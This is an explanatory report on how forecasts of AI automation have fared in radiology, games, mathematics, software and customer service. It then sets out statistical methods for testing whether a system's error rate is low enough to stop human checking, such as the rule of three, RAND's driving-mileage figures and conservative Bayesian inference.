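| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 76 more cancers, with only seven more false alarms. Readings per woman fell from just over two to about 1.15, so the system replaced most second readings, while radiologists still did all the first readings.

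Interval cancers are the best check on whether screening missed dangerous tumours. Their rate was 12% lower with AI, but the uncertainty ranges from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept the new method if they could rule out an increase of 20% or more, and they could. By this measure, dropping the second reader did little or no harm, but the result doesn't show that AI reduced missed cancers.

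The higher sensitivity also needs careful interpretation. Sensitivity here is the share of all known cancers that screening found, so finding more cancers raises it even if interval cancers don't fall. The 76 extra cancers came with only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Radiologists might have found many of the others at the next screening, in which case the women gained an earlier diagnosis. Some might never have caused harm, so finding them would be overdiagnosis. An expert panel in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* thinks a real benefit is more likely, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and hadn't spread to the lymph nodes. Sánchez points out that the trial measured neither deaths nor overdiagnosis.

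The trial also can't show what would happen if nobody read the low-scoring mammograms. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* gives some idea, using Norwegian screening records and two versions of a commercial system. The older version gave its highest score to 87.1% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, and the newer one to 93.5%, so reading only the highest-scoring mammograms would have missed 12.9% of those cancers with the older version and 6.5% with the newer one.

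The update halved the error rate on cancers that people can see but made no difference to interval cancers. Both versions gave the highest score to only about 45% of those. Some interval cancers may not have been visible in the screening images, in which case no software could find them there. Several competing systems also have nearly identical overall accuracy on Norwegian data, which the researchers say may mean that AI is approaching the limit of what it can do with these images alone. If they are right, a forecaster who extended the trend from the easier cancers would be too optimistic about the rest.

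### Whether Hinton was early or wrong

Hinton told the New York Times in May 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. He said he was wrong about the timing but not the direction, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed* reports that in the same interview he described AI as making radiologists more efficient and accurate. This is a forecast of automation supervised by radiologists, so it gives no reason to stop training them.

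Some hospital managers think the original forecast is now close to coming true. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, says AI could already replace a great many radiologists. AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk* quotes him and disagrees. Both sides have a financial stake, since hospitals would save on salaries and radiologists would lose them. MASAI gives Katz some support, because AI cut the reading work by 44% without an obvious loss of quality. But in American programmes, usually only one radiologist reads each mammogram, so the same saving there would mean removing the only reader, which MASAI did not test.

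Whether the forecast was wrong depends on its wording. El Espectador says Hinton was right that software would match or outperform doctors, which is fair for some narrow tasks. A commenter in the forum discussion *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton?* proposed a stricter reading, that deep learning could completely replace radiologists by November 2026 apart from any legal requirement for a doctor, but nobody has shown this. Anyone who calls the forecast early rather than wrong also needs to give a new date, because otherwise no further delay could count against it.

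A single general-purpose model can answer questions about any kind of image, so it could replace dozens of narrow products, though its accuracy might still drop at new hospitals. In September 2025, Datta and colleagues tested such models on 50 difficult cases in *Radiology's Last Exam*. Radiologists diagnosed 83% correctly, trainees 45%, and the best model, GPT-5, 30%. Developers have released several generations of models since then, so these scores are a baseline for measuring progress and don't show what the newest models can do. Fifty hard cases also can't establish an error rate on ordinary scans, where people get 95% to 97% right.

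In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on regulating medical devices that use generative AI. It suggests assessing a system's competence in a way loosely modelled on how doctors train and qualify. The amount of scrutiny would depend on the clinical importance of the task and how independently the system works, according to National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The discussion paper isn't policy, and the FDA was still collecting comments on it in October.

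## Forecasts for games, mathematics, software and customer service

The predicted dates for automating driving and radiology were too early. Predicted dates have also been too late, sometimes by years, mostly in games and mathematics, where a computer can immediately check whether an answer is right. In software and customer service, AI systems quickly took over a large part of the work, but people still do or check much of the rest.

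### Chess and Go

In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, thirty years after Simon's deadline. But chess programs could barely play in 1957, so Simon had no early gain to base his forecast on. A fairer starting point is November 1988, when a program called Deep Thought beat a grandmaster in a tournament, eight and a half years before Deep Blue's win.

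In Go, by contrast, progress came faster than predicted. In March 2014 the program Crazy Stone beat a strong professional who had given it a head start of four stones. Its programmer, Rémi Coulom, guessed that winning without a head start might take another ten years. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo did it in less than two, beating the European champion in October 2015. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one.

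AlphaGo learned partly by playing against itself. The rules of Go determine the winner, so each game gave it more correctly labeled examples using only computing power. In Hutter's model of the long tail, each extra nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, can take a hundred times as much data. A Go program can generate that data itself, while a shop has to wait for its customers to supply it.

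Winning a match also requires little reliability. AlphaGo lost one of its five games against Lee, and the match still counted as a triumph. In 2023 researchers published a strategy that beat KataGo, a program stronger than any human player, in more than 97% of games. An amateur who learned the strategy won 14 games out of 15. So even in Go, programs could still be beaten in a kind of position that rarely came up in normal play, years after they had overtaken people on average.

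### Forecasts of benchmark scores

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, set up a contest in which professional forecasters predicted the best scores on four benchmarks. Steinhardt (2022), in *AI Forecasting One Year In*, compared the first predictions with the results:

| Benchmark | What the system has to do | Forecast for 30 June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Solve competition problems | 12.7% | 50.3% |
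| MMLU | Answer multiple-choice exam questions | 57.1% | about 68% |
| Something Something v2 | Recognise actions in short videos | 73.0% | somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | Classify small images altered to fool it | 70.4% | somewhat lower |

The forecasters had not expected a score above 50% on MATH until 2025, and Steinhardt had thought even that was optimistic. The MATH and MMLU results were both far in the tails of the forecasters' probability distributions. The contest's software limited how wide a distribution they could enter, but that explains only part of the miss. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a respected forecasting group, about $2,500 to predict the MATH score for 2026, with no such limit. They gave about a one-in-four chance of a score above 50% by then.

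The 50.3% result on MATH came out on 30 June 2022, the day the question closed. The previous record was about 7%, so if the result had come out a day later, the forecasters would have been judged slightly too optimistic.

They also had almost no trend to extrapolate, because hardly anyone had tried the benchmark yet. A commenter on Steinhardt's post argued that this justified a much wider range of predictions. A low score on a new test may only mean that nobody has worked on it. The best score on LAMBADA, an earlier language test, rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the test's publication.

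Forecasts improved after that. Steinhardt (2023), in *AI Forecasting Two Years In*, reports that the best MATH score a year later was 69.6%, close to the middle of the range he had predicted. Forecasts on the public site Metaculus were about as accurate. Superforecasters, generalists with strong records on other subjects, still tended to forecast too low. In the first round of a 2022 tournament, they gave only a 5% chance of a MATH score above 55% in 2024. By September 2024, OpenAI's o1 had scored about 95%.

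Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median survey forecasts for 2025 were about right on research engineering and on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, and fairly close on computer use and software. But the median forecast for Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, was 20 points too low. Some forecasters had based their Cybench estimates on how hard the benchmark looked instead of extending the existing trend.

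Forecasters then began to underestimate progress again. The Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, said in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) scores predictions its author made in mid-January. By early March, her forecast for the length of software tasks that AI could complete half the time already looked too low.

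Mathematics was again one of the largest surprises. When Epoch released the hardest tier of FrontierMath in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version of the set. Scores on MATH had taken about three years to rise over a similar range.

Even so, 97.6% is less than two nines of reliability, and the corrected set has only 43 problems, so a system that failed 5% of such problems would have an 11% chance of solving them all. These forecasts therefore show that people often underestimate how fast a system gains its first nine, but they provide little evidence about the next two or three. Of Steinhardt's four benchmarks, progress was slower than forecast only on the one that measured behaviour under deliberate attack, though a single benchmark is weak evidence of a general rule.

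### How AI 2027 has done so far

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI companies automate their own programming and then, during 2027, build systems far more capable than people. It contains many predictions that others can check.

The first scorecard was AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), which compared the actual pace of change in each quantity with the pace predicted in the AI 2027 scenario. Overall, progress was about 65% as fast as predicted. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, rises from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual best score reached 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. But OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion in the scenario.

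The later *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) raised the overall figure, putting progress at roughly 70% to 90% of the predicted pace. Part of the increase may come from the group dropping some old predictions from the calculation, including those for benchmarks in mid-2025. Some non-technical predictions also went wrong. The scenario predicted that China's government would merge the country's AI projects by mid-2026, but the group thinks it would have heard if this had happened.

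At 75% of the predicted pace, the group's "automated coder" would arrive in mid-2027. The group defines this as an AI that the leading company would choose over its human programmers if it could keep only one of them for coding. An AI could meet that definition and still make mistakes that somebody has to catch.

The people who made these predictions also graded them, although they published their calculations. If the grades are roughly right, the scenario predicted faster progress than occurred but was much closer than the forecasts for driverless cars. Its hardest part is still untested, since most of the predictions graded so far concern benchmark scores, money and computing power.

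### Code that passes its tests

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real bug reports and feature requests from open-source software projects. For each one, an AI system changes the code, and automatic tests check whether the change works. In a real project, a maintainer, someone responsible for the code, would also read the change before merging it into the main version.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) measured how much difference this makes. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models, the newest from September 2025. To see how strict they were, METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and they accepted only 68% of these. METR didn't tell the maintainers which changes came from AI.

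METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would get an adjusted score of 50%. After this adjustment, the models' scores were still 24 percentage points lower than on the automatic tests, and the maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed those tests. They objected to some changes because the code was untidy, and to others because the change broke something else or didn't fix the fault.

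The models had only one attempt each, whereas a human programmer would normally respond to the reviewer's comments and try again. METR thinks better instructions would also remove many of the problems. Its result is a reason not to treat a test score as the share of work a model can finish. Newer models may do better.

Whether the gap between test scores and acceptance by maintainers is closing matters more to a forecaster. METR estimated that acceptance was improving 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores. When it included only models that had set a record on release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a margin of error several times larger. The data can't show whether acceptance trails test scores by a fixed amount or is falling further behind.

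Automatic tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that programmers often write a test to check one specific change, so it may reject a different solution that works equally well. METR found little sign of this in a small check, where only one of 27 problems had a change that failed the tests but that maintainers accepted.

Companies also review code written by people, so for much of this work nobody had met the standard for skipping review before AI arrived. Anyone who forecasts that programmers will stop reviewing AI-written code is therefore predicting that companies will trust it more than they have trusted code from their own staff.

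### When checking is cheap

The best evidence against a long wait for software automation comes from tasks whose results are easy to verify. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, the author says these tasks led him to much shorter timelines. He expects that by the end of 2026, AI will succeed half the time on reasonably difficult programming tasks that would take a person years or even decades, if the results are easy to check and the task doesn't need many new ideas. He also raised his probability that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028 from around 15% to just under 30%.

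Translating a large program into another programming language is a good example. The old program gives the right answer for any input, so a computer can compare the two versions millions of times without anyone reading the code.

Easy checks also make up for low reliability. Suppose a system succeeds on half its attempts, independently each time, and a test catches every failure. The chance of at least one success is 94% after four attempts and 99.2% after seven. If computing is cheap, the owner can rerun the system until an attempt passes.

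This only works for errors the test can detect. If half of the code that passes is unacceptable for other reasons, as METR found, then half of the output will be unacceptable however many attempts the system makes. It also fails if the system gets the same task wrong every time. The reliability of the test therefore limits how reliable the output can be, and a forecaster needs to know the reliability of each.

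### From more code to more software

Even good code goes through several more stages before anyone uses it. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. The figures below are for developers who adopted all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone.

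| Measure of output | Multiple of previous level |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Changes submitted for review | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

The developers made 180% more commits but only 30% more releases. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the work people still do between a commit and a release, such as reviewing changes and preparing the release. They estimate an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25 between AI output and the human effort that follows it, which means more of one does little to make up for a shortage of the other.

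To see how strong this effect is, suppose the output of one stage depends equally on the code coming in, X, and the human effort, H, and that both start at 1. With an elasticity of 0.25, the standard formula is:

output = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If the incoming code rises to 2.8 and human effort stays the same, output rises by 24%, compared with 26% if the supply of code becomes unlimited. This example assumes equal weights. Once people are the bottleneck, a better code-writing system adds little output until it can also do their part.

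The number of new apps rose in most of the four marketplaces studied, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise. The extra apps may be poor, or good ones may need longer to find users. The study is observational, and people who adopt a new tool may differ from those who don't. It also leaves out software that companies write for internal use, so it may miss some of the benefits.

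Estimates of how much time AI saves programmers vary just as widely. In a METR experiment in early 2025, experienced developers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI. In a later METR study, developers were 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast with AI, but METR thought this estimate was too low because AI enthusiasts were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff, surveyed in April 2026, estimated that AI made them about four times as fast.

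In September 2026, OpenAI, which has access to the best models, reported that more than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks its agents completed successfully had needed a person to intervene. The agents may have saved a great deal of time on these tasks, but this was still supervised automation.

### Klarna's customer service

The payments company Klarna made the best-known claim about automating customer service. In February 2024 it said that its AI assistant had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month. That was two-thirds of its customer service chats, and equal to the work of 700 full-time staff. The average customer's problem took under two minutes to solve, down from 11, and repeat enquiries fell by 25%. Late that year its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said AI could already do all human jobs.

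In May 2025 he told Bloomberg that the company had focused too much on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began hiring people again so that customers could always reach a person. Many commentators took this as proof that the automation had failed.

The rehiring was a smaller change than that, because Klarna's assistant kept most of the work. In November 2025 Klarna said the assistant was doing the work of 853 full-time staff, which was more than before the rehiring, and that it had saved $60 million. The company had automated the common requests almost immediately, then found that it needed people for more of the remaining requests than it had expected.

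None of these figures is an error rate. The 25% fall in repeat enquiries could overstate the improvement, because customers who give up after a wrong answer don't enquire again either. Klarna was also preparing to go public for much of this time, which gave it a reason to present itself as an AI success.

For the refund shop, Klarna's experience suggests that a system could take over most ordinary requests within months, but it gives little indication of when the last third would follow. Refund decisions also lack the automatic check that made progress so fast in mathematics. Someone usually has to recheck a claim to find out whether the system was right to refuse it.

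### Thousands of ordinary work tasks

Most evidence on forecasts comes from a few fields, but Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) tried to cover nearly all American occupations in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*. The MIT FutureTech researchers started with 18,786 tasks from the US government's list of what each occupation involves, and kept those that a language model might make at least 10% faster to complete. GPT-5 then wrote realistic examples of each task, each about 150 words long and containing all the necessary information.

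For each example, people with at least six months' experience in the occupation rated answers from five AI models, without knowing that AI had written them. They used a scale from 1 to 9, where 7 or more meant a manager would accept the answer without changes. The results so far cover 6,648 tasks, 41 models and 60,845 ratings. Overall, 60% of answers were good enough to use unchanged, about 50% were at least as good as an average worker's, and 27% were better.

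The title refers to two ways in which automation could arrive. If success rates fall steeply as tasks get longer, each new generation of models suddenly becomes able to do tasks of a certain length, like a wave crashing. If success rates fall gently, performance rises on all tasks together, like a tide. The researchers found the second pattern. Starting from a 60% success rate, a task ten times as long would have a success rate of about 53%. With the steeper slope they calculated from METR's software tasks, it would be about 34%.

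From the second quarter of 2024 to the third quarter of 2025, the best models' success rate on tasks that take a person about an hour and a half rose from 60% to 70%. If that pace continues, the researchers project success rates of 88% to 97% on most of these tasks by 2030. An earlier version, which ZDNET's *New MIT jobs report* (2026) covered in April, projected 80% to 95% by 2029. The researchers describe their projections as an upper bound because growth in computing power may slow.

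A 97% success rate would still mean a 3% error rate, above the 2.2% the refund shop needs before it can drop its check on $50 decisions. If the success rate keeps rising in log-odds at the pace that took it from 60% to 70%, the error rate on a typical 90-minute task would fall to 2.2% in about 2034. The date is rough because it relies on two rounded figures and on models that are now more than a year old. It also assumes that an answer needing edits is as bad as a wrong refund, though many such answers would still be useful drafts.

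The study also has no human baseline, since every answer came from a model. In METR's test, maintainers rejected about a third of the human-written changes that their own projects had accepted. If experienced workers are equally strict with each other, people might score far below 100% on this scale too, and AI could match them well before 2030.

Other features of the study could make the models look better than they would be at work. Each example included all the facts needed, and no task required opening files or talking to anyone. Answers could not exceed 700 words, even for work that takes a person several days. A reader may find such an answer convincing and miss faults that would appear when somebody tried to use it. This could also partly explain why success fell so little on longer tasks.

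### Eight cases side by side

The table puts the cases in this section next to driving and radiology. The lag runs from the early gain to the outcome.

| Task | Early gain | Forecast | Outcome | Lag | Cost of an error | Ease of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1988, first grandmaster beaten in a tournament | Champion by 1967 | World champion beaten in 1997 | 8.5 years | A lost game | Immediate |
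| Go | 2014, win with a four-stone start | About ten more years | Lee Sedol beaten in 2016 | 2 years | A lost game | Immediate |
| Competition mathematics | 2022, 50% on MATH | Just over 50% in 2025 | About 95% in 2024 | 2 years | A lost mark | Automatic, with an answer key |
| Research-level mathematics problems | After July 2025 | Experts too low on benchmarks in general | 97.6% in September 2026 | Under 14 months | A lost mark | Automatic, with an answer key |
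| Software fixes | 2024 to 2025 | 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 74.5%, with people still reviewing the code | Unfinished | From trivial to very large | Tests are cheap but miss a lot |
| Customer service chats | 2024, two-thirds of Klarna's chats | AI can already do every job | Most chats automated, people rehired for others | Unfinished | Usually small | Moderate |
| Driving | 2010, Google's 1,000 miles | Public use by 2017 | Driverless service in one area in 2020 | 10 years | Injury or death | Needs constant attention |
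| Radiology | 2017, pneumonia on chest X-rays | Better than radiologists by 2021, or 2026 at most | A few narrow uses without a reader | About 9 years, unfinished | Missed disease | Needs another expert |

Lags are shortest for tasks where errors do little harm and a computer can check the answer. This fits the mechanisms described earlier, since automatic checking lets a system practise on its own and lets its owner discard bad attempts, and the system doesn't need to be as reliable when its errors do little harm. Chess had both advantages but still took nearly as long as driving, perhaps because programs of that period depended more on faster computers than on practice.

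Much of the difference between the fast and slow cases in the table comes from using different criteria for automation. Go and mathematics count as automated when a system wins a match or gets a high score, while driving counts only when there is no driver in the car. If driving had needed only a high score on a fixed course, it would have counted as automated by 2010. If mathematics counted only when people relied on proofs without anyone checking them, the last two years of scores wouldn't be enough to show that it had been automated.

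The dates are flexible too. The lag for driving can be six to 13 years, depending on which demonstration you count from. With eight cases and this much flexibility, it would be easy to find a pattern even if none existed.

Famous cases are also a poor sample, because people remember forecasts that were bold and badly wrong. Suppose that out of 100 forecasts, 80 were about right, ten were many years too early and ten were many years too late. A history containing only the 20 memorable ones would make forecasting look hopeless, even though most of the forecasts were useful. Such histories also seldom include tasks that software took over with little publicity, or projects that looked promising and then quietly closed.

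Benchmarks lean towards work that models might soon manage, a selection problem that METR noted in its own tasks. A task that models still can't do after ten years attracts less attention, so benchmark scores probably make progress look faster and more general than it is.

Sets of forecasts fixed in advance are a better guide. Steinhardt's forecasters were too low on three benchmarks and too high on one. In the 2025 survey, the median forecast was close on four benchmarks and far off on one, and *AI 2027* has overall predicted somewhat faster progress than has occurred. These errors are mostly smaller than the ones in the table, and they go in both directions. But almost all of these forecasts are about scores and money. To build a similar record for unsupervised automation, forecasters would need to list ordinary tasks, write down the reliability each one requires, and wait to see when people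 stopped checking the AI's work.

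## Testing for failures that have not yet been seen

Suppose the refund shop tests its system on 135 requests and the system gets every one right. The shop can then be fairly confident that the error rate is below 2.2%, the level at which it can stop checking $50 decisions. For $5,000 decisions, where the limit is 0.022%, it would need about 13,500 requests without an error. Both numbers hold only if the test cases resemble the real ones, the failures are independent, and somebody knows the right answers.

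### The rule of three

If a system has error rate e, its chance of getting n independent cases right in a row is (1 − e)ⁿ. To find the highest error rate that is still plausible after a clean run, statisticians usually look for the value of e at which such a run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − e)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − e) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When e is small, ln(1 − e) is close to −e, so:

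e ≈ 3/n

This is the *rule of three*, under which no failures in n cases gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/n on the error rate. The shop's limits are one error in 45 decisions and one in 4,500, so it needs 135 cases without an error to meet the first limit (3 × 45) and 13,500 to meet the second (3 × 4,500). For a 99% success rate, the rule gives 300 cases, the number of tasks METR said it would need in each band of task lengths.

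If the system fails once, the tester has to add the chance of exactly one failure to the chance of none. Writing x for n × e, the equation becomes exp(−x) × (1 + x) = 0.05. Its solution is x = 4.74, so the upper bound is 4.74/n. Further failures raise it again:

| Errors found | Upper bound | Cases needed to show less than 2.2% | Cases needed to show less than 0.022% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00/n | 135 | 13,500 |
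| 1 | 4.74/n | 213 | 21,300 |
| 2 | 6.30/n | 283 | 28,300 |
| 5 | 10.51/n | 473 | 47,300 |

The 95% means that a system exactly at the limit would have a clean run of this length only one time in twenty. It is not the chance that the tested system is good enough. If the shop tries 14 versions that are all exactly at the limit, there is a 51% chance that at least one will pass by luck.

A test that allows no errors also rejects many good systems. A system with a 1% error rate, less than half the limit for $50 decisions, has only a 26% chance of getting all 135 cases right. A longer test that allows some errors rejects fewer good systems. With 1,000 cases, the shop could accept up to 14 errors and still keep the upper bound on the error rate just below one in 45, and the system with a 1% error rate would pass about 92% of the time.

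### How far a driverless car would have to drive

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research institute RAND, did this calculation for cars. Americans had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars were no deadlier, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years.

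Showing an improvement takes much longer, because the tester has to tell two similar rates apart. If the cars' true death rate were 20% below the human rate, they would have to drive about 5 billion miles to have an even chance of demonstrating it, and more than 11 billion to have an 80% chance. For a 5% improvement, the figure is 215 billion. Injuries and crashes are more common than deaths, so they need less driving:

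| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles without one to match people | Miles to show a 20% improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million | 11 billion |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million | 161 million |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million | 65 million |

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not show the cars were safe by test-driving them before putting them on sale. Fleets have grown since then. Waymo was driving about 50 million miles a quarter in spring 2026. At that pace, 275 million miles would take 16 months, but 11 billion would still take 57 years.

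The estimate of billions of miles also assumes that the cars are only slightly safer than human drivers. Over 578 million miles, a fleet could have up to two deaths and still keep the upper bound on its death rate at or below the human rate. Cars that were 80% less deadly than human drivers would have an 87% chance of staying within that limit. At Waymo's pace, driving that far would take just under three years. A large improvement is therefore much easier to demonstrate than a small one, but the evidence comes only after the cars are carrying passengers.

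The death rate for human drivers also changes. It fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, partly because of better vehicle design, so a fleet that spends years matching an old figure may still be less safe than current drivers.

### Failure rates too low to test

Some systems have to be far more reliable than a car. A common requirement for airliners is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that this isn't excessive, since a fleet of 1,000 aircraft with that failure rate would still have about a 10% chance of a catastrophic failure over 30 years.

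Nobody can directly test for extremely rare failures. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 NASA paper by Butler and Finelli, considers a flight system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. A single copy would run for an average of 1.1 million years before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait an average of 114 years for a failure, and one failure would give only a very rough estimate of the rate.

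They also examined whether programmers could take a shortcut by fixing each bug as it appears, recording how the failure rate falls, and extrapolating. In one experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs after the first fix and on 0.08% after the sixth. A straight line through the logarithms of these rates reaches the required level after 23 fixes. But even if that trend held exactly, finding the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years because it would cause failures so rarely.

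Littlewood and Strigini describe the same problem in a much less demanding system, used for military-style command and control. After 40 failures and fixes, testers had run the software for 22 times its average time between failures at that point, and after 130, for 71 times. Testers tend to meet the frequent faults first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves the software less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

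Another shortcut is to run two separately built systems and compare their answers. Suppose the shop has two refund systems, each wrong in 1% of cases, and sends every disagreement to staff. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong in only 0.01% of cases, which is within the limit of one in 4,500 even for $5,000 decisions. But if the systems share a fifth of their errors, both will be wrong in 0.2% of cases, nine times the limit. Butler and Finelli argue that experiments can't justify the assumption of independence at such low failure rates. Showing that both of the shop's systems are wrong in less than one case in 4,500 would take 13,500 cases, so comparing them doesn't avoid the long test.

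The shop can run that test much more easily than an aircraft maker can. A retailer with a million refund requests a year receives 13,500 in about five days, and its staff already review every decision during supervised automation. Because they catch only 90% of errors, the shop needs 15,000 reviewed decisions with no error found, which takes five or six days. It is harder to know whether those days resemble the rest of the year. In early January, for example, most requests would be for unwanted presents.

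### The share of cases of a kind nobody has seen

Past cases also provide an estimate of the chance that the next case will be of a new kind. This *Good–Turing estimate* is the share of past cases whose kind appeared exactly once. Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good developed it while breaking German ciphers during the Second World War.

Suppose the shop sorts 200 old requests like this:

| Kind of request | Number |
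|---|---|
| Arrived broken | 80 |
| Never arrived | 55 |
| Wrong size | 40 |
| Customer changed their mind | 17 |
| Paid for with a gift voucher | 2 |
| Six other kinds, one request each | 6 |

The estimate is 6/200, or 3%, because six of the 200 requests are the only ones of their kind. Each of those six would have been a new kind of request to somebody who had seen the other 199.

In Hutter's model, a system trained on these 200 requests would get every unfamiliar kind wrong. Even if it made no mistakes on the familiar kinds, its error rate would be about 3%, too high to drop the check. If it decided half of the unfamiliar requests correctly, the rate would be about 1.5%. The error rate therefore depends on how well the system generalises, which the shop can measure by testing it on kinds of request left out of the training data.

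The estimate is rough, since another 200 requests could easily contain three single cases or nine. It also depends on how finely someone sorts the requests. If every customer's story counts as its own kind, the estimate is 100%, and if there are only four broad categories, it is probably zero. It assumes that future requests come from the same mix as past ones, so it leaves out scams that nobody has invented yet.

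### Crediting earlier evidence without assuming too much

Developers usually know something about a system before its final test. They may have run simulations, or checked a simple emergency-stop mechanism that works independently of the AI. *Bayesian inference* combines this knowledge with the test results. The assessor uses the earlier knowledge to give each possible failure rate a starting probability, then raises or lowers that probability according to how well the rate predicts the results.

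When a test has few or no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on the starting probabilities. An assessor who chooses these for mathematical convenience may build in optimism that the evidence doesn't support. *Conservative Bayesian inference* reduces this risk. The assessor makes only a few statements that they can defend, such as "I am 90% confident that the system meets its design goal". The calculation then uses the least favourable starting probabilities that fit those statements.

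Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, applied this to Kalra and Paddock's example. Suppose the developer's goal is a car 100 times less deadly than human drivers, and the assessor is 90% confident before road testing that the car meets it. With no deaths in the test, the least favourable assumption has two parts. If the car meets the goal, it only just does. If it misses the goal, it is only just deadlier than people, which is the unacceptable rate that is hardest to detect. Let p be the human death rate, g the goal and n the number of miles without a death. Then:

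odds that the car is safe enough = starting odds × exp(n × (p − g))

An assessor who starts out 90% confident has odds of 9 to 1, and 95% confidence means odds of 19 to 1. To get there, the car needs 69 million miles, a quarter of RAND's figure. If the assessor starts out only 10% confident, the odds have to rise 171-fold and the car needs 476 million miles.

The formula also works for refunds. In the last column below, the limit is one error in 4,500 decisions and the design goal is ten times stricter.

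| Starting confidence that the system meets its goal | Miles without a death | Refund decisions without an error |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 69 million | 3,700 |
| 10% | 476 million | 25,700 |
| Not used (rule of three) | 275 million | 13,500 |

The shop can therefore shorten the test by nearly three-quarters if it has strong earlier evidence, but if that evidence is weak, it needs a longer test than the rule of three requires.

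A single failure greatly increases the mileage the method requires. To show a rate below 4.12 deaths per billion miles, starting from 90% confidence, a car must drive about 186 million miles if nobody dies. If one person dies, Zhao and colleagues calculate that it must drive 3.88 billion, more than three times what the 4.74 rule gives. This is because the least favourable assumption after a death is that a car meeting the goal would be almost perfect, which makes the death strong evidence that this car doesn't meet it.

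The weak point is the 90% starting belief, because an overconfident developer can enter it without good evidence and so skip most of the test. Zhao and colleagues say it is still an unsolved problem how to justify starting beliefs strong enough for the safety levels people want from driverless cars. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), a later paper on the same approach, explains that machine learning rules out most of the established ways of gaining confidence in a system from its design.

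Missing details in the records can also undermine the method. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied a monitor that decides whether to let a car's planned manoeuvre go ahead. The monitor can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a danger. If the log doesn't show which kind of failure happened, the assessor has to allow for both, and the paper shows that a seemingly cautious way of doing so can make unreliable software look safe. A refund shop should likewise record whether each error involved paying a false claim or refusing an honest customer.

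### Simulation, hard cases and near misses

Simulation can produce cases much faster than real use does, especially for systems that rarely have to act. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input a day and a tester can run each input in a tenth of a second, the expected test time for airliner-level reliability falls to 1.3 years. Flight controls process about ten inputs a second, so testing them at that rate saves no time.

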